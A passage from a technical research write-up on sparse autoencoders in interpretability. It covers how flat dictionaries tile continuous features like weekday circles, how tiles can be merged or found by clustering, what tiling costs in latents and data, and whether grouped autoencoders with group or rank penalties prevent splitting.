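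Subtracting the contributions of all latents outside the group before projecting should help. If those latents leave a tenth of the other features' squared length unexplained, the 17° falls to about 5°. But if a latent outside the group describes part of the circle, the subtraction removes that part too, so the method depends on the group including every latent that describes the circle.

A better readout would solve for all the active features at once. Fel and colleagues tried this on synthetic data, using subspaces learned by a mixture of factor analysers. That model assigns each activation to a single low-dimensional subspace, so it handles sums of features badly, and its own output explained only 38% of the variance of a typical feature. They then picked the few learned subspaces that best fitted each activation and solved for their contributions together by least squares, which raised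 the figure to 88%. Least squares on the true active subspaces reached 99%, so very little of the position is lost when the groups are right and it is clear which ones are active.

Two experiments on language models support the simpler projection. Bhalla and colleagues took the three latents that best explained weekdays in Llama, and another three for colours. For each group, projecting the original activations onto the span of the three atoms reproduced the geometry more faithfully than decoding the three latents or plotting their activations as coordinates. We would expect this from the circle example. If three latents each fired on one day, none would fire on the other four, but their atoms could still span the plane that contains all seven.

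Engels and colleagues checked whether Mistral 7B uses the merged plane. They gave the model prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", moved its representation of the starting day to another day's place on the circle, and measured how the model's score for the old answer changed relative to the new one. At layer 8, the old answer ended up 2.58 points behind with a circle fitted directly to the activations and 2.01 points behind with the plane from merged latents, so merging kept most of the effect. When they applied the same two planes at layer 6, the directly fitted one had no effect, while the merged one put the old answer 2.32 points behind.

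Both experiments used templated prompts, and ordinary text would be a harder test. Most of the other features in templated prompts hardly change from one prompt to the next, so their interference shifts the whole circle without blurring it.

### Atoms that tilt out of the plane

In a trained dictionary, the atoms of a tiled feature won't all lie in one plane. Training also fits each atom to whatever else tends to appear with its part of the feature, so the atom for Saturday might include a little of "sport" and the atom for Monday a little of "work".

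Suppose each of the eight atoms tilts 30° out of the plane, each in a different direction. Their span now has eight dimensions, and projecting onto all of them admits twice as much interference as projecting onto the plane alone. Principal component analysis of the atoms fixes this by finding the directions they have most in common. The two leading components have 13 times the squared weight of any other, so the right number of dimensions is obvious. The plane they define is about 16° off the true one. With 24 tiles instead of eight, the error falls to about 9° because the tilts average out, so having many tiles helps in finding the subspace.

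If all the atoms tilt the same way, the part they share becomes a separate dimension. The main direction in the weekday and month clusters of Engels and colleagues was intensity, so this seems to happen in practice.

### Why the tiles are hard to find

ICA components that share a circle are active on the same inputs, so they are easy to pair. With tiles, neighbours have similar atoms and fire together if they overlap, but tiles on opposite sides of the circle have opposite atoms and never fire together. A rule that groups similar latents, or latents that fire together, would separate the opposite tiles unless it can link them through the tiles in between.

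Counting joint firings shows how much evidence there is. The table assumes the circle is present on 1% of inputs, with every angle equally likely.

| Pair of latents | Cosine of their atoms | Joint firings per million inputs | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint tiles, neighbours | 0.71 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Disjoint tiles, opposite | −1 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Overlapping tiles, neighbours | 0.71 | 1,250 | 6.3 |
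| Overlapping tiles, opposite | −1 | 0 | 6.3 |
| Four-latent basis, east and north | 0 | 2,500 | 25 |
| Four-latent basis, east and west | −1 | 0 | 25 |

In a spanning dictionary, the east and north latents fire together 100 times as often as chance predicts, so they are easy to group. In a tiling dictionary, neighbouring tiles that overlap exceed chance by an even larger factor, and linking neighbours connects all the tiles around the circle.

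Disjoint tiles are hard to identify from how often they fire together. Each fires on one input in 800, so two unrelated latents with the same firing rate would fire together only 1.6 times in a million inputs on average, and about one such pair in five would never do so. A dictionary of 32,768 latents has 537 million pairs, so if all its latents fired this rarely, more than 100 million unrelated pairs would look the same by this measure as two tiles of one circle.

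More data helps, up to a point. After about 13 million inputs, fewer than one unrelated pair should have failed to fire together by chance alone. The number of inputs needed grows with the square of the feature's rarity, so a circle present on 0.1% of inputs would need 1.3 billion. But many unrelated features are mutually exclusive for reasons other than chance. For example, a latent for Python code and a latent for French poetry may never fire together, however much text a researcher collects.

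The problem nearly disappears if the researcher already knows which inputs contain the feature. In 1,000 such inputs, two independent latents that each fire on an eighth of them would fire together about 16 times, and the chance that they never do is less than one in a million. Gurnee and colleagues could assemble the ten character-count latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku because they knew the count at every token, but finding a feature that nobody has thought to look for is much harder.

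### Grouping latents by direction

Engels and colleagues looked for such features by comparing atoms. The simplest version of their method links every pair of atoms whose cosine exceeds a threshold and treats each connected set as a cluster. For the eight-tile circle, any threshold below 0.71 links each atom to its neighbours, which puts all eight in one cluster, even those on opposite sides. A higher threshold splits the circle into eight separate clusters. If the threshold is too low, atoms for unrelated features join the cluster.

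This method depends on tiling. The four atoms of a signed basis have pairwise cosines of 0 and −1, so no positive threshold links any of them. Engels and colleagues relied on the sparsity penalty to produce enough atoms for clusters to appear.

They also used spectral clustering, which divides the whole network of similarities at once. They then inspected the activations reconstructed from each cluster's latents alone. This revealed the weekday and month circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and a circle for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. So merging can recover a continuous-looking structure without labels.

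Picking out the interesting clusters took more work. Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by combining two measures of irreducibility. The weekdays ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. A slightly different way of combining the measures moved the months to 105th. A researcher who inspected only the top 20 would have missed the months in both rankings. Engels and colleagues found few other features they could interpret, and they don't know whether few exist or the clustering missed them.

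Methods that look for a shared subspace can group opposite atoms. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) used k-subspace clustering, which assigns each atom to the closest subspace, refits each subspace to its atoms, and repeats. All eight tiles lie in one plane, so in principle they should end up in the same cluster.

Here too, the group is detectable because it has more atoms than are needed to span the plane. Any two atoms define a plane, so two perpendicular atoms give no geometric sign that they belong to the same circle. In a space with thousands of dimensions, eight atoms are extremely unlikely to lie in one plane by chance.

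Levinson applied the method to 16,384 latents from Gemma 2 9B, looking for triangles and their higher-dimensional analogues. A network could represent the probabilities of three possible situations as a point in a triangle, with one corner for each situation. Thirteen clusters of 4 to 26 latents passed the geometric screening, compared with three when Levinson shuffled the latents into random groups of the same sizes.

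For each cluster, Levinson then tested whether the position in the triangle predicts the model's next word better than the best single latent. If one latent predicts just as well, the apparent triangle may be what Levinson calls a tiling artifact, a set of detectors that happens to fill a triangular region. Five of the 13 clusters passed this test on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of the random clusters did. In the clearest case, the position explained 61% of the variance in the model's predictions, and the best latent explained 54%.

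This test doesn't rule out tiling in the sense used for the circle. A single tile is inactive over most of its feature, so a position computed from all the tiles should easily outperform it. Passing shows only that the group carries more information than one of its members. The eight failures are more surprising, although the test was strict, because Levinson picked the best latent separately for each predicted word. Using all the latents in the cluster as predictors would better show what the merged position adds or loses.

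Levinson also tested the method on a small transformer trained on sequences from five independent random processes, so the five features to recover were known. Grouping the atoms of a 256-latent TopK autoencoder into six clusters gave one cluster for each process and one left over. On average, the matching cluster explained 61% of the variance in its process, ranging from 31% to 89%. These figures are for the best of many settings, but they come from whole clusters, which makes this one of the most direct tests of merging so far. Merging may not account for all of the missing 39%, because the transformer might not represent the five processes fully. Predicting the processes from the full activation vector would show how much of the loss happens in the autoencoder and the clustering.

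### Grouping latents by when they fire

Bhalla and colleagues argue that the direction of an atom says little about which feature it belongs to, and that researchers should look at firing patterns instead. They compared five measures of how closely two latents are related:

- the cosine between their atoms
- how often one fires given that the other does
- the correlation between their activations
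- pointwise mutual information, which compares joint firings with the number expected by chance
- the coupling in an Ising model

The Ising model comes from the physics of magnets. It gives each latent a value s of +1 if it fires and −1 if it doesn't, and sets the probability of a whole firing pattern proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ).

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to fire together and negative if one tends to be off when the other fires, after allowing for all the other latents. If a third latent explains why two others fire together, the coupling between those two is zero. Bhalla and colleagues then group latents with strong couplings of either sign, so they treat mutual exclusion as evidence that two latents belong together.

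The comparison used the three best latents for each of three concepts in Llama: colours, weekdays and temperature. A good measure should give high values between latents for the same concept and low values between latents for different concepts. Ising couplings and the conditional firing rate did this most clearly, while the cosine and the correlation failed.

Nine latents are a small sample, and they were probably chosen in a way that puts cosine similarity at a disadvantage. If Bhalla and colleagues selected them one at a time, as in their main analysis of Llama, the same method applied to the eight-tile circle would select the atom at 0° and then one at 90°, and the cosine between those two is zero. In that case, the result doesn't contradict Engels and colleagues' finding of weekday circles using cosines.

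The success of the conditional firing rate also suggests that the latents for each concept often fire together. The test therefore provides little evidence about disjoint tiles, where the Ising model should have its biggest advantage.

The synthetic tests are encouraging but fairly easy. When the autoencoder's budget was moderate, the couplings formed clear blocks that matched the true manifolds, and decoding each recovered group reproduced its manifold's shape. But every manifold was present on one input in 12. If such a manifold were split into eight disjoint tiles, any two of them would be active together about 109 times per million inputs if they were independent, so it is easy to detect that they never are. For a circle present on 1% of inputs, the expected count is 70 times lower. The fitting procedure also penalises extra couplings, and would probably drop the ones that connect rare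 tiles first.

On a BatchTopK autoencoder for Llama, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political leaning without being given these concepts in advance. It also found an unexpected group that tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless call recovery after training "possible but unreliable". They describe it as a workaround, mainly because many latents respond to more than one thing. A latent for numbers ending in 7 could belong with years, ages and prices, but their clustering method puts each latent in one group. They also expect clear groups when the couplings within a feature are all positive or all negative, and poor ones when the signs are mixed, as they report for real autoencoders.

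### Two comparisons that leave out most of the tiles

Two studies report that autoencoders that learn groups of latents during training recover continuous features much better than flat autoencoders do, but neither study merged a complete set of tiles.

Dalili and Mahdavi tested whether the latents that detect a family of concepts, such as weekdays, also identify which member of the family a text mentions. They used ten families in GPT-2, including months, countries, colours and animals. For each, they trained a linear classifier on either one group of six latents from a grouped autoencoder or up to six separate latents from a flat dictionary. The classifier identified the right member 86.2% of the time with the grouped latents and 68.9% with those from the best flat dictionary.

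A classifier that uses only six tiles can't do well on a large family. If each of the 12 months has its own latent, six latents identify six months, and the classifier can only guess among the rest. When all months are equally common, its accuracy can't exceed 58%, while with all 12 latents it could be close to 100%.

The selection rule is an even bigger problem. Dalili and Mahdavi considered only latents that fire on at least half of a family's examples. A latent for Monday fires on about a seventh of the day-of-the-week examples, so it doesn't qualify. The rule therefore excludes ideal tiles and keeps latents that respond to most members of a family, which may carry little information about which member is present.

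Raising the budget to 24 latents on each side narrowed the gap from 17 points to 8, with the grouped autoencoder at 94.8% and the flat one at 86.7%. However, in a set of smaller dictionaries with about 30 active latents per input, all three flat types scored exactly the same with a budget of 24 as with a budget of six, presumably because no other latents passed the selection rule.

Fel and colleagues compared the flat and grouped autoencoders on synthetic data with 128 features, four of them present at a time. Half of the features were single directions and half were curved shapes such as circles and spheres. For a feature with a d-dimensional subspace, they scored the flat autoencoder on its d best-fitting latents and the grouped ones on one whole group. The flat autoencoder's R², the share of a feature's variance that these latents reconstructed, averaged about 0.53. The three grouped versions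 scored between 0.93 and 0.97.

*Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun's summary of the work, presents this choice of the best latents as an advantage for the flat autoencoder. Choosing the best latents helps a dictionary that spans its features but penalises one that tiles them. The flat autoencoder in this test allows negative activations, so a single latent can cover two opposite stretches of a circle. The next table shows how three perfectly trained dictionaries would score on a circle.

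| Dictionary for one circle | R² with the best two latents | R² with all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 perpendicular latents, both active | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 latents, one active at a time | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| 12 latents, one active at a time | 0.17 | 0.99 |

Finer tiles bring the merged group closer to a perfect score but lower the score of the best two latents. A score of 0.53 is therefore good evidence that the flat autoencoder did not span the curved features. That average also includes straight features, each of which a single latent can represent, so the average on the curved features alone may be far lower. But the score doesn't show how much of each feature a researcher could recover by merging all its latents. According to the same summary, flat autoencoders mostly fragment a feature's geometry rather than lose it.

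### An experiment that would settle it

A proper test would use synthetic data with known features, like the data of Bhalla and colleagues or Fel and colleagues, and merge all the latents that describe each feature. It should begin with perfect grouping, which is possible because the true features are known, by assigning each latent to every feature it helps to reconstruct. This would show how much merging can recover when the groups don't have to be discovered.

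For each group, the researcher would measure the angle between the merged subspace and the true one. They would also measure the error in position under four readouts: the original decoder, a new linear readout from the group's latents, projection of the original activation, and least squares over all the active groups. Large groups need a control because even 40 random atoms in a 128-dimensional space would capture 31% of any feature. The researcher should reduce every group to the feature's true dimension before scoring it, and compare it with random groups of the same size and firing rate.

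The next step is to repeat the measurements with groups found by cosine clustering, subspace clustering and the Ising model, and to make the features rarer, from 10% of inputs down to 0.1%. Any drop from the first set of scores comes from having to find the latents. An autoencoder trained with groups, with the same number of latents and the same budget, would give the comparison that the two existing studies lack. If this autoencoder beats even the perfectly grouped tiles, the flat dictionary has lost something that merging can't restore. If it beats only the automatically grouped ones, better clustering could close the gap.

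To adapt the member-prediction test on GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi would only need to drop the rule that a latent must fire on half of the examples, and give the classifier every latent that fires more often on the family than on other text. Merging the latents for artificial circles planted in Llama's activations would be a stronger test, because researchers would know the true plane and every true angle.

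## How many latents does tiling use up?

Researchers fix the number of latents in a dictionary before training, so a latent that tiles a continuous feature can't represent anything else. How many latents tiling uses up depends on how training divides the N latents among features of very different frequencies. Michaud and colleagues study this with an allocation model adapted from Brill (2024). The original model, in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, describes how a neural network divides its capacity among clusters of related data.

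### Dividing a fixed number of latents

Suppose feature i is present on a fraction pᵢ of inputs and has nᵢ latents. Let Lᵢ(nᵢ) be the average loss, including the sparsity penalty, on an input that contains only this feature. Michaud and colleagues assume that each latent fires for one feature only, that its atom lies in that feature's subspace, and that the subspaces are perpendicular. Real dictionaries violate all of these assumptions to some degree, but with them the losses simply add up. The best dictionary minimises

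p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …, subject to n₁ + n₂ + … = N.

In the easiest case, no features are continuous. Each is a single direction, either present at strength 1 or absent. A feature's first latent lowers its loss from 1 to λ, and additional latents don't lower it further, so the best choice is one latent for each of the N most common features.

Michaud and colleagues assume two power laws for continuous features. The frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on each feature falls as n^−β, where n is the number of latents that tile it. When β is small, adding latents lowers the loss slowly, but the loss keeps falling even after many have been added.

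At the optimum, moving a latent from one feature to another can't lower the total loss, so one more latent must save the same amount on every feature. That saving is about βpᵢnᵢ^−(1+β). Setting it equal for all features gives

nᵢ = (D/i)^γ, with γ = (1+α)/(1+β),

where D is the rank of the rarest feature that still gets a latent, and therefore also the number of features found. Adding up the latents gives

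N = D^γ × (1 + 2^−γ + 3^−γ + … + D^−γ).

If α is below β, γ is less than 1 and the sum in brackets grows as D^(1−γ). N is then proportional to D, so a dictionary twice as large finds twice as many features. If β is below α, γ is greater than 1 and the sum approaches a constant. N then grows as D^γ, which means that D grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so using ten times as many latents increases the number of features discovered only fivefold. The remaining latents tile common features more finely. Michaud and colleagues call this regime pathological.

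### A single feature can take almost everything

They also simulated a milder case with α = 0.5, in which only the most common feature is continuous and every other feature needs just one latent. When β was much smaller than α, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents tiled the continuous feature.

The equal-savings rule reproduces this result if β is 0.05. In units of the top feature's frequency, the 97-millionth tile saves 0.05 × (9.7 × 10⁷)^−1.05, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The feature ranked three-millionth has a frequency of (3 × 10⁶)^−1.5, also about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so giving that feature its first latent saves about the same amount.

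Tiling the continuous feature with 97 million latents only reduces its loss to 0.40, from the 0.50 it would be with one million. As a result, the dictionary misses 97 million features that it had room for. Missing them barely affects the loss because together they make up only about 0.04% of all feature occurrences.

A falling loss is therefore poor evidence that a larger dictionary has found more features. For example, Shi and colleagues describe a data distribution on which 1,000 randomly constructed latents have a lower combined loss than the best two-latent dictionary.

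### What is α?

Michaud and colleagues found that between the 100th and the 10,000th most active latent, the firing rate fell as rank^−0.74 in a Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,000 latents and as rank^−0.57 in one with 32,000. They suggest that α would be about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent matched one feature.

That range seems to contain an error. The model defines the frequency of feature i as i^−(1+α), so slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 correspond to α = −0.26 and α = −0.43. A negative α can't hold for an infinite list of features, because the average input would then contain infinitely many of them. It could hold over the measured ranks if frequencies fall faster beyond them. Over the measured ranks, α would be below any positive β, and the number of features found would grow roughly in proportion to N.

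Firing rates may also be a poor guide to feature frequencies. If ten tiles split a feature that is present on 1% of inputs, they look like ten features present on 0.1% each. Firing rates also depend on the type of autoencoder. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that the most active latent in a typical ReLU or JumpReLU dictionary (Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU) fires on at least 99% of inputs, compared with about 60% for TopK.

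Michaud and colleagues offer another estimate of α, which they call highly speculative. If features are the units of computation that larger language models acquire, α should match the exponent with which those models improve as they grow. Published values of that exponent are 0.07 and 0.34. The table shows how much the choice of α matters when β is 0.05.

| α | Growth in features found | Gain from ten times as many latents |
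|---|---|---|
| −0.26 | proportional to N | 10 times |
| 0.07 | N^0.98 | 9.6 times |
| 0.34 | N^0.78 | 6.1 times |
| 0.5 | N^0.70 | 5.0 times |
| 0.7 | N^0.62 | 4.1 times |

### What is β?

The value of 0.05 comes from measurements on the hollow hyperspheres with dictionaries of up to 10,000 latents. The simulation extends this trend to 97 million latents, which is risky because the loss can't fall to zero. With λ = 0.1, no code for a point at radius 1 has a loss below 0.0975. This floor flattens the measured slope but doesn't affect the best allocation, which depends only on how much another latent would reduce the loss.

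With ideal codes, the part of the loss above the floor falls as n^(−2/m) for a feature of intrinsic dimension m. Brill uses the same exponent for approximating a function with constant pieces. A hollow sphere in eight dimensions has m = 7 and an exponent of 0.29, well above 0.05. If α is 0.5, the sphere is still in the pathological regime, but features with fewer than four intrinsic dimensions are not. The year, a colour and the number of characters in a line all have three or fewer.

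When the radius varied, the loss stopped falling at about 2d latents, as if β were infinite. Michaud and colleagues think this is probably the strongest argument against pathological scaling. The argument may not apply to TopK autoencoders, which can select the same latents at every radius. Michaud and colleagues are also unsure about features like the character count, which have few intrinsic dimensions but twist through many others.

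The allocation model predicts that a dictionary's total loss falls as N^−α or N^−β, whichever is slower, so measurements on whole dictionaries give a further clue. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, fitted scaling laws to 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. About five-sixths of the way through each model, with 50 active latents, the exponent was roughly 0.15, close to an earlier figure of 0.18 for GPT-4. If the allocation model holds, the smaller of α and β is near 0.15 there, but we can't tell from this which one it is. The fits also leave out any floor on the loss, which makes the exponents too low.

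In a separate experiment, Zaher and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on 150 synthetic manifolds. Among those with at least seven intrinsic dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell as width increased, compared with 9% for curvature alone. This supports the idea that β depends mainly on intrinsic dimension. But for the Gemma models, they measured the intrinsic dimension of a whole layer's activations, which can't be converted into a β for any single feature.

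Michaud and colleagues say they have not resolved whether real autoencoders scale pathologically, because they don't know the true frequencies or shapes of the features. The answer could also differ between layers.

### What is the 21st latent on a circle worth?

For a hollow circle, we don't need to guess β. With n latents, the circle's L1 penalty exceeds the minimum by about λπ²/(3n²), so adding one more lowers the penalty by about 2λπ²/(3n³). This is 0.66/n³ when λ = 0.1. The first latent on a single-direction feature lowers the loss by 1 − λ, or 0.9. The ratio of these reductions shows how much rarer than the circle such a feature can be before a latent is better used as another tile on the circle.

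| Latents already on the circle | Saving from one more | A new feature saves as much if it is rarer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.012 | 77 |
| 8 | 0.0012 | 740 |
| 12 | 0.00036 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 0.000078 | 11,500 |
| 48 | 0.0000058 | 155,000 |

If the circle is present on one input in ten, its 21st latent is worth as much as the first latent for a feature present on one input in 115,000. A large dictionary contains many features that rare, so it should also tile common circles finely.

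However, the number of tiles grows only with the cube root of the circle's frequency. If the rarest single-direction feature in the dictionary appears on one input in a million, a circle that appears on 10% of inputs should get 42 latents, and one that appears on 0.1% should get nine. A circle that appears on one input in 100,000 should get three, the fewest that can reach every point. Fine tiling therefore affects the common features, which are few.

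Tiling therefore uses few latents in total. If every feature were a hollow circle and α were 0.5, the best allocation would average about 3.7 latents per circle, slightly fewer than the four in a signed basis. In the 100-million-latent simulation, replacing the continuous feature with a circle would reduce the latents it takes up from 97 million to about 9,000.

A TopK limit makes tiling more attractive if it leaves the circle only one active latent. The squared error is then about π²/(3n²), without the factor λ, and the 21st latent reduces the error as much as a first latent on a feature only 1,300 times rarer. At the same cut-off for rare features, the circle gets about twice as many tiles.

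These calculations assume ideal codes and a training process that finds the best allocation, and real dictionaries don't follow them closely. For example, if α is 0.5, doubling a dictionary's size should give each circle about 1.4 times as many tiles, but Gurnee and colleagues found similar tiles for the character count in dictionaries of different sizes.

The known continuous features also use a small share of the dictionary. Ten of the 10 million latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku's crosscoder represent the character count. The 77 month latents that Dalili and Mahdavi found in Mistral 7B are 0.12% of the dictionary, so 100 features like the months would use about 12%.

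If tiling does use up most of a dictionary, the cause is more likely to be common features with many intrinsic dimensions, which nobody has yet identified. Such features would also be hard to detect by looking for latents with close neighbours. Few Gemma Scope latents have a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97, but if 10,000 atoms were placed at random on a sphere in eight dimensions, an atom's nearest neighbour would typically have a cosine of only about 0.94. The typical cosine would not reach 0.97 until there were more than 130,000 atoms.

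### The data needed to see every tile

Tiling may also increase the amount of training data an autoencoder needs, because a latent can't learn its part of a feature without examples from that part. This data is slow to produce. Dalili and Mahdavi report that producing Mistral 7B's activations for a million tokens takes about 25 times as long as training their autoencoder on them.

They derive a lower bound for a fixed dictionary in which each sample activates exactly one of N latents. For every latent to be active at least once with probability 1 − δ, the number of samples must be at least

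(N − 1) × ln(N(1 − δ)/δ).

This is the coupon collector's problem, in which collecting the last few coupons takes most of the time. For comparison, they prove that a number of samples proportional to d²/ε² is enough to estimate the feature's subspace with error ε. The next table applies both results to features of strength 1 in a 4,096-dimensional layer, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Each atom covers a line through the origin, as in their covering bound.

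| Feature | Atoms needed | Samples needed to see every atom | Samples that guarantee the subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 16 | at least 86 | 615,000 |
| Sphere in eight dimensions | at least 34 million | at least 700 million | 9.8 million |

The last column gives a number of samples that is enough to learn the subspace, but far more than necessary. Dalili and Mahdavi's samples contain no noise and lie exactly in the subspace, so d of them are almost certain to span it. That means two samples are enough for the circle and eight for the sphere. Noise and other features would raise these numbers, but the subspace should still need much less data than the tiles, even for the circle, where the table suggests the opposite.

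An autoencoder must also see a tile far more than once to learn it. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) measured how many different activations an autoencoder needs before more variety stops helping. They trained BatchTopK dictionaries on Llama-3.1-8B for a fixed number of steps, repeating smaller sets of activations more often. In the longest runs, a dictionary with 16,000 latents needed 20 to 40 million different activations, and one with 128,000 needed 160 to 320 million, which is roughly 1,200 to 2,500 per latent in both cases.

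Replay can't supply examples that are missing from the stored set. A circle present on one input in 100,000 would appear about 200 times in 20 million activations. If 24 tiles divided it equally, each would have about eight examples. Koriagin and colleagues did not test continuous features, so their results don't show how much of the data requirement comes from tiling. Larger dictionaries also need more data because they include rarer features.

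Even when a rare feature has its own latent, that latent may be unreliable. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) compared TopK dictionaries for GPT-2 with 3,072 and 12,288 latents. A reliability score for rare features fell from 0.650 in the smaller dictionary to 0.585 in the larger one, while the score for common features stayed above 0.95. The number of active latents also increased, so width alone may not be the cause.

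### Why merging doesn't free the latents

Suppose 24 latents tile one circle. Merging them after training replaces 24 entries in a researcher's list with one two-dimensional feature, but it doesn't free any latents for other features, because training fitted their encoders and atoms to the circle. A signed basis would have needed only four latents. The features that the other 20 could have represented remain in the reconstruction error or mixed into other latents.

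In the 100-million-latent simulation, perfect merging would shorten the list to 3 million entries but would not recover the 97 million missing features. To recover some of them, a researcher would have to replace the tiles with a basis and retrain the spare latents. Under an L1 penalty, the spare latents could return to the circle, because a basis padded with spare latents is unstable under ideal codes, so the researcher would have to keep them away from the circle or change the penalty.

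## Does penalising groups instead of single latents stop the tiling?

If a dictionary tiles because training penalises each latent separately, penalising whole groups of latents instead should stop the tiling. Dalili and Mahdavi built an autoencoder with this kind of group penalty, as did Fel and colleagues, so this can be checked.

### How a grouped autoencoder works

A grouped autoencoder divides its latents into fixed groups before training starts. If each group has r latents, the encoder computes r numbers for group g,

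z_g = E_g x,

and keeps the s groups for which the length ‖z_g‖ is greatest. It sets all the others to zero. The decoder adds up what is left,

x̂ = D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + …,

where the columns of D_g are the atoms of group g. The numbers inside a group may be negative, and a group is either on with all its latents or off.

Dalili and Mahdavi use this design, as do two of the three versions that Fel and colleagues tested. One of those two, the Grassmannian version, also forces the atoms in a group to be perpendicular and uses them as the encoder. The third version, the group lasso, adds a penalty λ(‖z₁‖ + ‖z₂‖ + …) to the loss instead of limiting the number of groups.

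All these rules depend only on the length of a group's vector of latents, z. If a group has two perpendicular atoms in the plane of the unit circle, then z = (cos θ, sin θ), which has length 1 at every point, whereas an L1 penalty on the two numbers would vary around the circle. Rotating the atoms within the plane changes the individual numbers but not the length or the reconstruction, so the training objective is the same for every pair of perpendicular axes. Independent component analysis also favoured no particular axes for a circle.

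### The circle under a group penalty

With λ = 0.1 and half the squared error as the reconstruction term, the best code for this group is 0.9 times the point itself, and the loss is 0.095. A flat dictionary reaches this loss only in the limit of infinitely many tiles. One group of two latents is enough to reach it, so adding more atoms can't lower the loss further.

The inactivity certificate confirms this. A new group with perpendicular atoms should switch on only if the residual's projection onto its subspace is longer than λ. Here the residual has length exactly λ, so no projection of it can be longer, and the new group stays off wherever its atoms point. In a flat dictionary, the same test failed for every new direction in the plane.

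However, a group penalty doesn't increase the loss when groups split the circle either. If a second group that spans the same plane took over half of the circle, the loss would still be 0.095. Splitting also leaves the loss unchanged if the rule allows one active group and has no penalty, because each group reconstructs its half exactly. Penalising groups instead of single latents removes the advantage of tiling, but something else has to determine whether the dictionary uses one group or several.

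### Theorem 3

Dalili and Mahdavi break it by adding a second term to the loss. For each group, they add η times the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of D_gE_g, the matrix that maps the input to the group's contribution. If a group passes d perpendicular directions through unchanged and blocks the rest, its nuclear norm is d. The term therefore penalises groups that use more dimensions than they need, and it also penalises a second group for every direction it copies from the first.

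Their Theorem 3 covers a single feature whose activation vectors are spread evenly over a full sphere of radius t in d dimensions, where d is at least two. It assumes that each group has at least d latents, only one group may be active, and η lies between 0 and t²/d. Under these conditions, every arrangement that minimises the average loss sends almost every input to the same group, and that group's contributions span exactly the feature's subspace.

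The proof uses the fact that any portion of the sphere with positive probability varies in all d directions, so two groups that divide the sphere between them both incur a penalty for the same directions. On the unit circle with η = 0.1, a single group has a loss of 0.19. If one group handles the points within 45° of the horizontal axis and another handles the rest, the loss is at least 0.33. With η = 0, both arrangements have a loss of zero.

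The single group in this theorem is therefore due to the rank penalty as well as the grouping. At k = 1, the same penalty would also increase with each extra tile in a flat dictionary, so the theorem does not isolate the effect of grouping.

The theorem doesn't extend to several features at once. For that case, Dalili and Mahdavi cite a guarantee that an idealised greedy procedure finds the right groups if the dictionary is known and no two groups overlap too much. With ten active groups, the largest cosine between any two groups' subspaces must be below 1/19, or about 0.05. In a GPT-2 dictionary they trained with ten active groups, the median pair among the 500 most active groups had a largest cosine of 0.13, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

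### A prior in which whole subspaces switch on

Fel and colleagues reach group sparsity differently, by starting from what a researcher should believe about the code before seeing the activation. In their model, each feature is present with probability p. If it is present, its position is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball in its own b-dimensional subspace. The activation is the sum of the features present, plus Gaussian noise of variance σ².

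By Bayes' rule, the most probable code for a known dictionary is the one that minimises

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active groups), with λ = σ² ln(V(1 − p)/p),

where V is the volume of the ball. A feature incurs a cost for being present and none for where it lies in its subspace. A flat limit instead charges b for a b-dimensional feature, which makes it attractive to approximate each stretch of the feature with a single atom. Fel and colleagues conclude that tiling is the predictable result of using the wrong prior.

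The form of this penalty follows from the assumptions, but its size depends on the units. For p = 0.01 and a disk of radius 1, λ is 5.7σ². Measuring the same activations in units ten times smaller makes λ 10.3 times the noise variance. The derivation also assumes that whole subspaces switch on and off, so it isn't evidence that a network's features do. Fel and colleagues suspect that group sparsity would be the wrong prior for language and video.

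### Do trained groups stay whole?

Dalili and Mahdavi trained a grouped dictionary on the synthetic circle, sphere and helix that their flat dictionaries had tiled. It also had 256 latents, arranged in 64 groups of four, with only one group active at a time. As the theory predicts, a single group responded across the whole of each shape, even though the other 63 groups were available to divide it.

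They also trained grouped autoencoders on the synthetic data with 256 features of 1 to 16 dimensions, this time without the rank penalty, which isolates the effect of grouping. With 32 active latents in total, four groups of eight explained 83% of the variance of the 16-dimensional features, compared with 47% for the flat dictionary. The grouped autoencoders explained less of the variance of single-direction features, 92% instead of 99.6%, because each group used eight of the 32 active latents on a feature that needed one.

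Dalili and Mahdavi report that one or two groups were enough to span each feature in this experiment. This doesn't rule out splitting, because the count is of the fewest groups that span the feature's subspace. If 24 atoms tiled a circle, two neighbouring atoms would also be enough to span its plane.

In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) found that features can still be split across groups. They trained the Grassmannian version on 128 synthetic features, half of them straight and half curved, with four present on each input. The autoencoder had 256 groups of three latents and four active groups, which is close to ideal for these data. Some curved features still ended up in two groups. The features that split varied across ten training runs, and every feature was captured by a single group in at least one run.

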